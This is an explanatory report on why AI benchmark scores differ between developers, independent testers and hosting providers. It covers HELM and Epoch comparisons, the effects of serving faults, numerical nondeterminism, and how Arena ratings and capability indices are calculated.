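The closed models are commercial products tuned to follow requests. The 17 open entries appear to be base models, although the HELM post does not confirm this for any of them. None of the open entries has "chat" or "instruct" in its name, the labels developers usually give tuned versions. A Stanford AIMS Lab page that uses HELM-style names follows the same custom, listing "qwen2.5-72b-instruct-turbo" but plain "llama-2-7b", "olmo-7b" and "phi-2". Another sign is that Claude was the only family whose prompts Mai and Liang had to change.

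If so, the table contains no tuned open model and no closed base model, so it cannot separate the effect of access from that of tuning. Tuning could easily matter, because HELM's examples alone did not get Claude 3 to reply with a single letter. Suppose GPT-4 chose the right option 86.4% of the time, as OpenAI reported, but wrote something other than a bare letter in 4.6% of its replies. HELM would then record 82.4%, which is the score it reported. HELM published the replies, so anyone could count how many had this problem.

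The Claude results give some support to this explanation. The three Claude 3 models, which Mai and Liang told to answer with only one letter, lost an average of 2.2 points, while the two older Claude models lost an average of 4.8. But the older models differ in other ways too. HELM also tested the public version of GPT-4, not the version in OpenAI's paper, which may explain part of GPT-4's 4-point loss.

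A better test would be to run the tuned versions of Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and the other open models with HELM's prompts. If they also scored about 3 points below what their developers reported, tuning and format would be the likely cause.

### Epoch's check on GPQA

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, avoided part of this problem when it compared eight developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, with its own measurements. It tests only chat or instruct versions, so the open and closed models in the comparison are all tuned. It asks each model to reason before answering, gives no solved examples and leaves the system prompt empty.

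| Model | Access | Reported | Epoch | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Closed | 87.5 | 87.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 86.4 | 84.8 | −1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 85.7 | 84.5 | −1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | 74.9 | 73.2 | −1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 71.5 | 71.7 | +0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | Open | 71.1 | 70.7 | −0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 69.8 | 67.0 | −2.8 | 2.8 |
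| Mistral Large (July 2024) | Open | 48.6 | 51.3 | +2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch found no statistically significant difference for any model and concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch used a third-party figure that Mistral had endorsed. Excluding that model, the closed models averaged 1.25 points below their reported scores and the three open models averaged 1.0 point below. The gap between closed and open models almost disappears here, which is evidence against secrecy being the main cause of HELM's result. However, this comparison covers only seven models, and both the models and the benchmark differ from those behind HELM's result.

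Epoch's test would also miss a moderate overstatement, though it can rule out large ones. It counts a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 times the standard error, a measure of how much Epoch's own score could vary by chance. The difference must therefore exceed 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.1. HELM's average loss of 3.1 points would not be significant for any model in Epoch's table.

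It did find one large discrepancy, in a model outside that table. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Epoch ran the test 16 times and measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. By the same calculation, the gap is 3.3 standard errors, too large to be chance. The model isn't in the table because Epoch included only the best model it had tested from each developer, so the table could be missing other cases like this one.

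Epoch attributes the discrepancy to different evaluation settings, but says the exact cause is hard to find because testers often do not report their prompt and temperature. Epoch's own settings give no credit for a reply that does not state its choice in the form "Answer: {LETTER}". Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% for this reason, below the 25% expected from guessing.

### What outsiders cannot test

Explaining why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 10 points lower on HELM than Anthropic reported would require the prompt, the sampling settings and the model itself, but Anthropic retired the model on October 28, 2025. With an open-weight model, a tester can keep a copy and try different settings one after another.

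Token probabilities are often missing as well. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic has never supplied them for Claude. Google supplied them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI supplied the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but none for GPT-5. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, it supplied at most five, and only in some configurations.

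Even a list of the five most probable tokens is not enough for every scoring method. In the bread question from the LLaMA-65B case, the top five were "The" and the four letters, so a tester could compare the letters. But scoring "Gas released by yeast" in full would require the probability of every token in it, including any too improbable to make the list. As *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out, a tester without the necessary probabilities must either score generated text, which adds variation from prompts and answer extraction, or trust the developer's number.

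Developers also restrict what a tester can send. Anthropic's interface for Claude 2 rejected any prompt not laid out as a conversation between "Human" and "Assistant", so Mai and Liang could not use HELM's standard prompt. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company has removed temperature and two related sampling settings from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026. A tester using that version cannot set the temperature to zero to reduce random variation between runs.

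A closed product may also contain more than a language model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, list hidden system prompts, filters, web search and other components that can affect a reply. They call this a credit assignment problem, since an outsider cannot tell how much of a score comes from the model. This matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method worked than to a customer, who buys the whole product.

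A model can change after someone publishes its score. Michaelov and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to decide whether numbers were prime. Scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Because the questions were yes-or-no, a change in which answer the model favoured could cause a swing that large without much change in its arithmetic. Either way, a model's March score was a poor guide to its performance in June.

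Models can also become unavailable. In 2023 OpenAI discontinued access to code-davinci-002, one of the base models in Chain-of-Thought Hub's table, which made earlier papers that had used it difficult to reproduce. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) mentions that a previous paper by the same researchers was among them.

The closed models in HELM's table have now been withdrawn too. Anthropic retired Claude Instant in November 2024, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, Claude 3 Opus in January 2026 and Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026. Google Cloud lists Gemini 1.0 Pro as retired in April 2025, and a Google email reposted by a customer in *Vertex* announced the end of the PaLM models in the same month. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the tested version of GPT-4, and by November no longer listed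 it among upcoming shutdowns. Models in Epoch's table are also being withdrawn. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, and OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-5 on December 11.

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to them for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the models' weights and hopes to make past models public again at some point. Other companies that host Claude models set their own retirement dates, so some versions may remain available through them for longer.

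### Open-only suites and mixed suites

These restrictions are the main argument for testing only open models. Hugging Face kept closed models off its leaderboard because their interfaces could change unpredictably and because it could not run them on its own machines, as it did with every other model. When users in a Hugging Face discussion asked it to add GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as familiar reference points, the maintainers refused for the same reasons.

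Anna Rogers, quoted in Willison's *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, proposed a narrower rule for research papers, that nobody should have to compare a new system with a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible. Researchers may still test closed models. The ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for language-processing conferences, similarly advises reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines.

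Open weights allow outsiders to check a developer's scores but don't guarantee that anyone will. In *The novelty exposed* (2026), Türkoğlu examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found only eight in which the developers had rerun the comparison models under one set-up. Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected results for almost 50,000 model-benchmark pairs in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), and in 98.2% of them only one party had reported a score. For 180 pairs with scores from both the developer and an outsider, the developers had published none of the basic settings needed for a rerun, while the outsiders had published 16.6% of them.

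Open models' scores can also differ widely between sources. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on a method for tuning open models, notes that GPT-OSS-120B scores 58.29 on the Multi-challenge benchmark in an NVIDIA report and 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. Companies may also run the same weights differently, so testers have full control only if they run the model locally.

A suite that excludes closed models may leave out the systems that people most want to know about. Epoch AI prioritizes leading models because it aims to track the best performance available. *Clembench* (2023), which tests models by having them play conversational games, included GPT-4 and Claude although its researchers considered closed models "less than ideal" for academic work. At the time, the tested models seemed to be the only ones able to follow the games' rules. The researchers recorded the date of each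 test and whatever version information they could get, so that readers would at least know which product each score applied to.

Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for existence proofs, where one success shows that a task is possible, and for producing solutions that someone can check independently. They consider closed models suitable for evaluation and comparison only in principle, because no provider they knew of guaranteed lasting access to exact versions. This standard makes sense for scientific claims that should hold years later. A company choosing a model this month doesn't need that guarantee, and a suite limited to open models can't show whether a closed product would do the job better.

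Some tables combine closed models' scores reported by their developers with open models' scores measured on a general-purpose harness. Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand* argues that open models usually lose points in these comparisons because the harness does not match how they were trained, while frontier labs can use special prompts for individual benchmarks. Mai and Liang avoided this difference in method by running every model themselves, but their prompts probably suited the open base models better than the tuned closed ones.

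## The same open-weight models served by different companies

Many testers of open-weight models pay a provider, a company that hosts the model and answers requests over the internet, because a single copy of a large model can occupy 4 to 16 data-centre chips. Popular models have many providers. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 for DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025.

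Epoch AI tested how much the choice of provider affects a model's score on GPQA-Diamond. It ran GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI), GLM-4.6 (Z.ai), Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) and two Kimi K2 models (Moonshot AI) through a range of providers, kept everything else the same and averaged four runs. Scores differed between providers for every model. Epoch's chart for GLM-4.6 covers 15 providers and shows scores of about 80% at Together and Fireworks and less than 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

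A score below 40% doesn't mean that the model chose the wrong option on most questions. Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. If f is the share of questions that never get a complete reply, then:

score = (1 − f) × accuracy on complete replies

A host whose copy of GLM-4.6 answers 80% of questions correctly will score 40% if half its replies fail to arrive.

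### Service faults and counting rules

Epoch names the providers behind each fault. The last column is a judgment about what a more patient tester could have recovered:

| Fault | Providers | Would retrying later help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate-limit errors | Mainly Fireworks (through OpenRouter), GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow | Yes |
| Empty or cut-off replies | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks (through OpenRouter) | Perhaps |
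| Token limit below the advertised one | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras | No |
| Reasoning setting lost | Amazon Bedrock (through OpenRouter) | No |

A provider returns a rate-limit error when requests arrive faster than it allows. Four runs of GPQA-Diamond make 792 requests, so a benchmark reaches these limits much sooner than a person typing questions. The errors were most common for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers and that donated the credits for this part of the experiment. They lowered scores because Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers. On its public benchmarking site, Epoch normally clears all errors before reporting a score, and OpenRouter's GPQA-Diamond leaderboard uses only successful runs. If 30% of requests failed and 80% of the rest were answered correctly, the score would be 56% in Epoch's experiment and about 80% under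 either of the other rules.

Empty and cut-off replies are a fault of the service, because they occurred even when the model had not reached its token limit, and a paying customer would get them too. Epoch lists AtlasCloud among the providers with this fault but not among those mainly affected by rate limits, so AtlasCloud's low GLM-4.6 score probably reflects a real defect. Mancer had both faulty replies and rate limits. Fireworks also had both when Epoch used it through OpenRouter, but scored about 80% when Epoch connected to it directly, so the connection route can affect scores as much as the choice of provider.

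Three providers cut replies off at a lower token limit than they advertised, even though Epoch had requested more. Retrying rarely helps, because the model needs a similar amount of reasoning the second time. The cutoffs mostly affect the questions that take the most reasoning, which are probably the harder ones. Epoch dropped providers whose limits were too low for the test. For example, GPT-OSS 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond, and Novita was among the providers that allowed fewer. Including these providers would have widened the spread in scores.

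GPT-OSS 120B has three levels of reasoning effort, but OpenRouter did not pass the chosen level to Amazon Bedrock correctly, and the model performed the same at all three. This kind of fault is the hardest to notice, because a tester who ran only the highest level would have received normal-looking replies and no error message.

Epoch also found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. They tend to fix serving bugs over time, but testers want to publish scores as soon as a model comes out.

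### How large a gap can be noise

Epoch compared the effect of the provider with the effect of prompt and temperature. Testers use different prompts and temperatures even for a test as simple as GPQA-Diamond. For example, EleutherAI's harness uses a default temperature of 0 for models accessed through an API and adds "Let's think step by step", while OpenAI's script for GPT-OSS uses a temperature of 1.0 and a prompt that requests only the answer letter. With GPT-OSS 120B at high reasoning effort, average scores under different settings ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch did not find the differences statistically significant, and it saw variation of that size without changing the settings.

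The gap of 6 points is 12 questions. The standard error of one run's score, with accuracy p on n questions, is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) = 0.030

The standard error of each score is 3.0 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √2 times as large, or 4.2 points, so a difference is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 8.3 points. The 74% and 80% are also the lowest and highest of several results, which tend to be further apart than two results picked at random. If four settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3.0 points, the best and worst would differ by 6.2 points on average.

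This calculation is cautious because it treats the questions as a fresh random sample each time, although every setting used the same 198. With fixed questions, only the randomness in the model's replies matters, and it contributes at most 3.0 points to one run. It contributes less if the model gets many questions right every time. Averaging over runs reduces it further, but Epoch's post doesn't state how many runs went into each average. The prompt or temperature may therefore have had a real effect of a few points that the test was too small to establish.

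Averaging four runs per provider halves the error to at most 1.5 points at this accuracy and lowers the threshold for detecting a difference between providers to about 4 points. A 40-point gap is far above that. With enough runs, smaller gaps can also be detected. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* cites a 2025 test in which GPT-OSS 120B scored 6.3 points lower on Amazon Bedrock than at the leading provider, with 16 runs each. By the same formula, 16 runs lower the threshold to about 2 points. Durner adds that higher accuracies were reported later.

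### Providers against a self-hosted copy

Epoch's experiment compared providers with one another, so it had no independent measure of what the weights could do. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models and their hosts, launched an index in August 2026 that provides one. The company runs the official weights on its own servers as a reference, then gives the same three tests to each endpoint (one provider's version of one model). The tests cover tool calling, hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and recall from long documents. The index is the average of an endpoint's three scores, each taken as a percentage of the reference score.

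The results in Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) date from October and early November:

| Model | Endpoints | Significantly below reference | Range of index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 0 | 97.5 to 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 to 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 to 104.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16 | 5 | 78.2 to 104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 to 101.5 |
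| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 to 99.9 |

Of the 103 endpoints, 24 fell below the reference. With 95% confidence intervals, only two or three would be expected to do so by chance. But all 22 hosts of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched the reference, so hosting a model for the public doesn't have to reduce its accuracy.

Token limits again caused the largest losses. One GLM-5.3 endpoint cut replies off at 16,384 tokens and scored 7.6% on the HLE questions, compared with 63.6% for the reference. Epoch might have dropped such a host from its comparison, while Artificial Analysis tests each endpoint at the longest output the endpoint allows and counts the result. Two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints had no cut-off replies but produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same setting. They scored 48.4% and 48.6%, compared with 55.4% for the reference.

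Tool calling, in which a model sends requests to other software, can fail because of small errors such as a wrong data type. Two endpoints for Muse Spark Open returned booking IDs and similar values as numbers where the tool required text. They scored 49.9% and 50.7% on tool calling, compared with 59.1% for the reference, but stayed within 2 points of the reference on the other tests. Because the index averages three tests, a host that scores 49.9% on tool calling and matches the reference on the other two still gets about 95. A developer building an agent would need to look at the separate scores.

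Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered scores less than these faults did. All three GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints with 4-bit weights scored statistically in line with an 8-bit reference. Artificial Analysis could not explain why one endpoint scored low on two tests, even though its replies were not shortened and its reasoning was not reduced.

### Different replies from the same machine

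A tester who runs the weights locally avoids the provider's limits, but the same prompt can still produce different replies, even with greedy decoding. Computers round after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total.

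Tiny differences like this matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and the rest of each response depended on that word.

On a single machine, the order of additions changes mainly because of batching. A server processes several requests together, and its software may divide the sums differently for a large batch than for a small one. One user's reply can then depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect by sending Qwen3 235B the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000 replies included 80 distinct versions. All of them matched for the first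 102 tokens, and then 992 replies placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". After Thinking Machines changed the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time from 26 seconds to 42.

Yuan and colleagues attribute part of the variation in replies to parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines disputes this, because the calculations a model uses to generate text give the same result every time if the batch is the same. Either way, changing the batch size or hardware can change the reply.

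To measure the effect on scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding under 12 set-ups that combined two types of chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. The scores of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. AIME has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three of them. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. Models that write long chains of reasoning generally varied more, since they have more chances to diverge.

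Yuan and colleagues advise testers to average several sampled runs and publish error bars, or to use FP32 if they can do only one greedy run. Averaging works well against rounding noise, which should not systematically favour wrong answers, but it does not correct for a token limit, which lowers the score in every run.

### How developers check their hosts

A model's developer has reason to care about faulty hosts because users may blame the model. Moonshot AI investigated complaints about low benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking and found that many came from the wrong sampling settings. The company made its own interface enforce the correct settings, but then found differences between its service and other hosts that settings did not explain.

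Moonshot AI's first public check of hosts, described in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), concentrated on tool calls. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* page, the program sends Moonshot's prompts to a host and compares the replies with those of the official service. One measure is F1, which combines the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that the host also made.

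F1 = 2 × first share × second share / (first share + second share)

Suppose the official service calls a tool on 50 prompts and a host calls one on 40, with 36 prompts in common. Taking the official service as the reference, the host's precision is 36/40 = 0.90, its recall is 36/50 = 0.72, and its F1 is 0.80.

With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot released a broader set of six checks. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* matches most of them to faults they should expose:

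- A preliminary check confirms that the host enforces the required sampling settings. A host must pass it before the benchmarks begin.
- OCRBench, a text-recognition test, takes five minutes and shows whether image input works at all.
- MMMU Pro tests how the host prepares images for the model.
- AIME 2025 requires long replies, which bring out memory bugs and damage from quantisation that short tests miss.
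- The tool-call check carries over from the earlier program.
- SWE-Bench tests complete coding tasks, but Moonshot has not released this part.

The whole procedure takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before release, and it plans a public leaderboard of the hosts' results. Because Moonshot sells access to Kimi too, it is grading its competitors against its own service. Artificial Analysis uses a separate reference and found 10 of 12 Kimi K3 endpoints in line with it, though nobody has shown that this is because of Moonshot's checks.

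OpenAI also added a compatibility test for hosts to the GPT-OSS code (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

These checks can also find mistakes in the developer's own release. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's tool-calling results for Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The post advises users to download a version with an updated chat template, so someone who kept the original download could have the right weights and still get worse results.

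### What the model's name guarantees

A provider may serve a different model from the one it names. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models by comparing their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" with how often each of 94 models gives each answer. Of 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick matched Google's Gemma 4. Two of its three replies also identified it as Gemma 4, and the billed token counts were exactly those Gemma 4 would produce. The provider said it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts, and the endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter.

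On the day of Parikh's audit, four of ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick that did not specify a provider were billed for token counts that matched that endpoint's. A benchmark run the same way could have combined results from two companies' models in one score. Another endpoint's answers were consistent with the correct Kimi K2.5 weights running with reasoning wrongly switched off.

A tester who runs the weights locally can rule out the host's set-up as the cause of an unexpected score, but the weights don't include everything that affects a score. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the chips, software version, number format and launch settings for each reference copy. The reference copy of Muse Spark Open also needed a correction to the software that reads tool calls. Li and colleagues propose treating each hosted model as a "service object", defined by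 its model version, provider and date of measurement. To repeat a score obtained through a provider, a tester would also need to know the route, the output limit and the rule for failed requests. The repeat may still fail if the provider has changed its set-up since the original test, but running the weights locally can show whether the host is responsible.

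## Arena and the automatic indices in November 2026

In the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard on Arena, which rates models by visitors' votes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tied for seventh with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from benchmark scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score.

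Those two models also scored higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on a second index, from Artificial Analysis. The Arena ratings below come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The index scores come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026).

| Model | Arena, text | Arena, web development | Artificial Analysis index |
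|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 (1st) | 1769 (4th) | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 (5th) | 1819 (2nd) | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 (7th) | 1824 (1st) | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not in the top 15 | 1766 (5th) | 62 |

The table that Arena (2026) dated November 22 has no OpenAI model in its top 15. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17 and may not have had a text rating yet, because Arena lists a model only once it has enough votes. That does not explain the absence of the older GPT-6 Astra, which had been on the text leaderboard since September.

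Arena's own table also puts Claude Fable 5.2 eighth with 1502, instead of seventh with 1503. The difference is far too small to matter.

### From votes to ratings

Arena's voters do not know which two models they are comparing, so a company's reputation cannot sway them unless they recognise a model by its style. Most votes used to come from people who had chosen to compare two models. Since March 2026, Arena has also interrupted 10% of its ordinary one-model chats with a comparison between two randomly chosen models, and it began counting those votes in May. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the requests in these comparisons are longer, harder and more often about coding. The change tightened the ratings but altered the mix of requests behind them.

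To turn votes into ratings, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from the results of pairwise contests. The model gives each competitor a strength and assumes that:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If A is 1.5 times as strong as B, it should win 60% of their contests. Arena reports strengths on a logarithmic scale borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

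P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Predicted win rates depend only on the differences between models' ratings. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave all the predicted win rates unchanged, so a rating of 1527 has no meaning by itself, and ratings from separate leaderboards are not comparable.

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. With these ratings, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The order of the votes doesn't affect the ratings, unlike in chess, where ratings change after every game.

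One number per model cannot reproduce every pattern of votes. Suppose three models meet in pairs, with 100 votes for each pair:

| Pair | Actual wins for the first model | Wins expected from the fitted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 55 |
| B against C | 60 | 55 |
| A against C | 55 | 60 |

The first two results suggest that A should beat C about 69% of the time, but it wins only 55%. Perhaps C is good at a kind of request that A handles badly. The best-fitting ratings place each model about 35 points from the next, which makes C look like A's easiest opponent when it is actually the hardest. Arena's ratings are likewise averages over both opponents and requests.

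### What a 24-point lead means

Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Fable 5.2 by 24 points in the weekly report. The expected win rate is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−24/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.871) = 0.534

If voters compared Gemini and Claude 100 times and always chose one, they would prefer Gemini about 53 times.

Arena computes confidence intervals for its ratings by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, sometimes drawing the same vote more than once, and recalculates the ratings. After many repetitions, the spread of a model's ratings shows how much they depend on which votes happened to come in. Gemini 4 Carbon had 1527 ± 10 from 4,262 votes, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1503 ± 9 from 5,216. If the two errors are independent, the 24-point gap has a margin of error of √(10² + 9²), or about 13.5 points. That puts Gemini's expected win rate between 51.5% and 55.4%, so its lead is probably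 real but small.

The order below first place is much less certain. The following week, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 1502 ± 8, an interval that includes the ratings of the models from fifth to fourteenth place. Arena has also published a range of plausible ranks for each model. In June, for example, a Moonshot model ranked 31st, with a range from 23rd to 43rd.

More votes usually narrow the interval, but the total for Gemini 4 Carbon, the first-place model, fell slightly. It had 4,273 votes in the report that IT之家 published on November 16, 4,262 a week later and 4,255 the week after that. Over the same period, Gemini 4 Argon's total rose from 20,779 to 28,856. Gemini 4 Carbon seems to have stopped receiving new votes, so its rating is based on one early batch.

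The intervals account only for random variation in which votes were collected, not for the possibility that a different group of people, or the same people with different requests, would prefer another model.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted replies. In August 2024 the Arena team introduced style control, a method for separating that taste from the rest of a model's rating, and it became the default in 2025. The method adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form, the program replaces the rating difference in the win formula with:

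rating of A − rating of B + c × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B) + similar terms for headings, bold text and lists

The program estimates c and the ratings together from the votes. Suppose c is 100 points, and one model typically writes 600 tokens and another 400. The length term is 100 × 200/1,000, or 20 points. If the model that writes more wins as often as a 20-point lead would predict, style control attributes the whole lead to length and gives the two models the same rating. Those 20 points are nearly as large as Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Claude Fable 5.2.

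When the Arena team first applied the method, length mattered much more than any of the formatting features. The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Style control adjusts only for the features on its list, which has none for flattery, confidence or warmth. It can also overcorrect for length, because some long replies win by being more complete. The votes alone don't show whether a model is padding its answers or adding useful examples.

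Arena handles other biases in the same way. In votes from interrupted chats, it found that people favoured the reply on the left, and that a model had an advantage if another model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term for each bias. The second may arise because a sudden change of style mid-conversation is jarring.

### From benchmark scores to an index

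The Epoch Capabilities Index also uses an S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry kind, but a model's opponents are benchmarks instead of other models. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A program chooses all these values together so that the expected scores come close to the real ones. Suppose two models have capabilities of 174 and 164, and every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. Their expected scores are 80% and 60% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 160, but 99.5% and 98.8% on one with a difficulty of 120. Strong models therefore differ mainly in their scores on hard benchmarks.

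Unlike a plain average, this approach doesn't require a result for every model on every test. Epoch AI fits the curve to 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models, leaving out any model with fewer than four results. Epoch ran 13 of the benchmarks itself, took 32 from other organisations' leaderboards and relied on developers' reports for the other 14, including MMLU and GSM8K. Some of the inconsistencies in developers' scores can therefore carry over into the index.

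Before fitting, Epoch rescales the scores so that random guessing scores 0, as Hugging Face did on its leaderboard, and adjusts for known mistakes in the answer keys. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers. A perfect model would therefore score only 57%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 40/57, or about 70%.

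For each benchmark, Epoch takes a model's highest score across reasoning effort settings and providers. This keeps a bad host or a low effort setting from lowering the model's score, but it also means that an index value may combine results from different set-ups. Taking the highest score also rewards repeated testing, because even equally good settings will score differently by chance. Each Arena entry, by contrast, refers to one named setting.

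### Why the rankings differ

Human voting alone cannot explain why Claude Fable 5.2 did worse than Gemini 4 Carbon on Arena's text leaderboard. Arena's web-development leaderboard also uses blind votes, and Claude came first there. It led Gemini by 55 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 58%.

The type of request probably matters more. Requests on the web-development leaderboard produce pages that voters can view and click on, so they easily notice a broken button. Arena describes its text leaderboard as a test of "everyday chat", where a capable model may have few chances to show an advantage.

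Two leaderboards about software can also rank models differently. When Arena restricts the text leaderboard to requests about software and IT, Gemini 4 Carbon still leads and Claude Fable 5.2 drops out of the top 15, although Claude is first when people ask for a working website. GPT-6 Astra is fifteenth in the software and IT category with a rating of 1527, the same rating Gemini 4 Carbon has in first place overall, which shows why ratings from different lists should not be compared.

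Models perform almost equally well on many everyday requests. Granite 4.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good home computer, has a text rating of 1305. Under the win formula, it has a 22% chance of beating Gemini 4 Carbon, but on a benchmark of hard mathematics it would hardly ever solve a problem that the larger model could not.

A mixture of easy and hard requests can even reverse the order of two models. Imagine that 5% of requests are hard and that one model wins 90% of the votes on them. On the other 95%, where both replies are good enough, voters find it slightly dull and choose it 47% of the time:

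0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.47 = 0.49

The model is about 6 points behind overall, though it is much better at hard problems. An index built from difficult benchmarks would put it well ahead. Each result would be correct for its own mix of requests.

Reasoning effort explains part of Claude Fable 5.2's lead on the Artificial Analysis index. The model scored 65 at its maximum setting, at an average cost of $26.54 per task, compared with $4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz points out that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62 at the next setting down, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. It also ran at its maximum setting on Arena's text leaderboard, so lower effort does not explain its place there.

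GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, but voters on Arena's web-development leaderboard saw no clear difference between the two. The newer model was 2 points ahead there in one week and 3 points behind in the next, with margins of error of up to 15 points.

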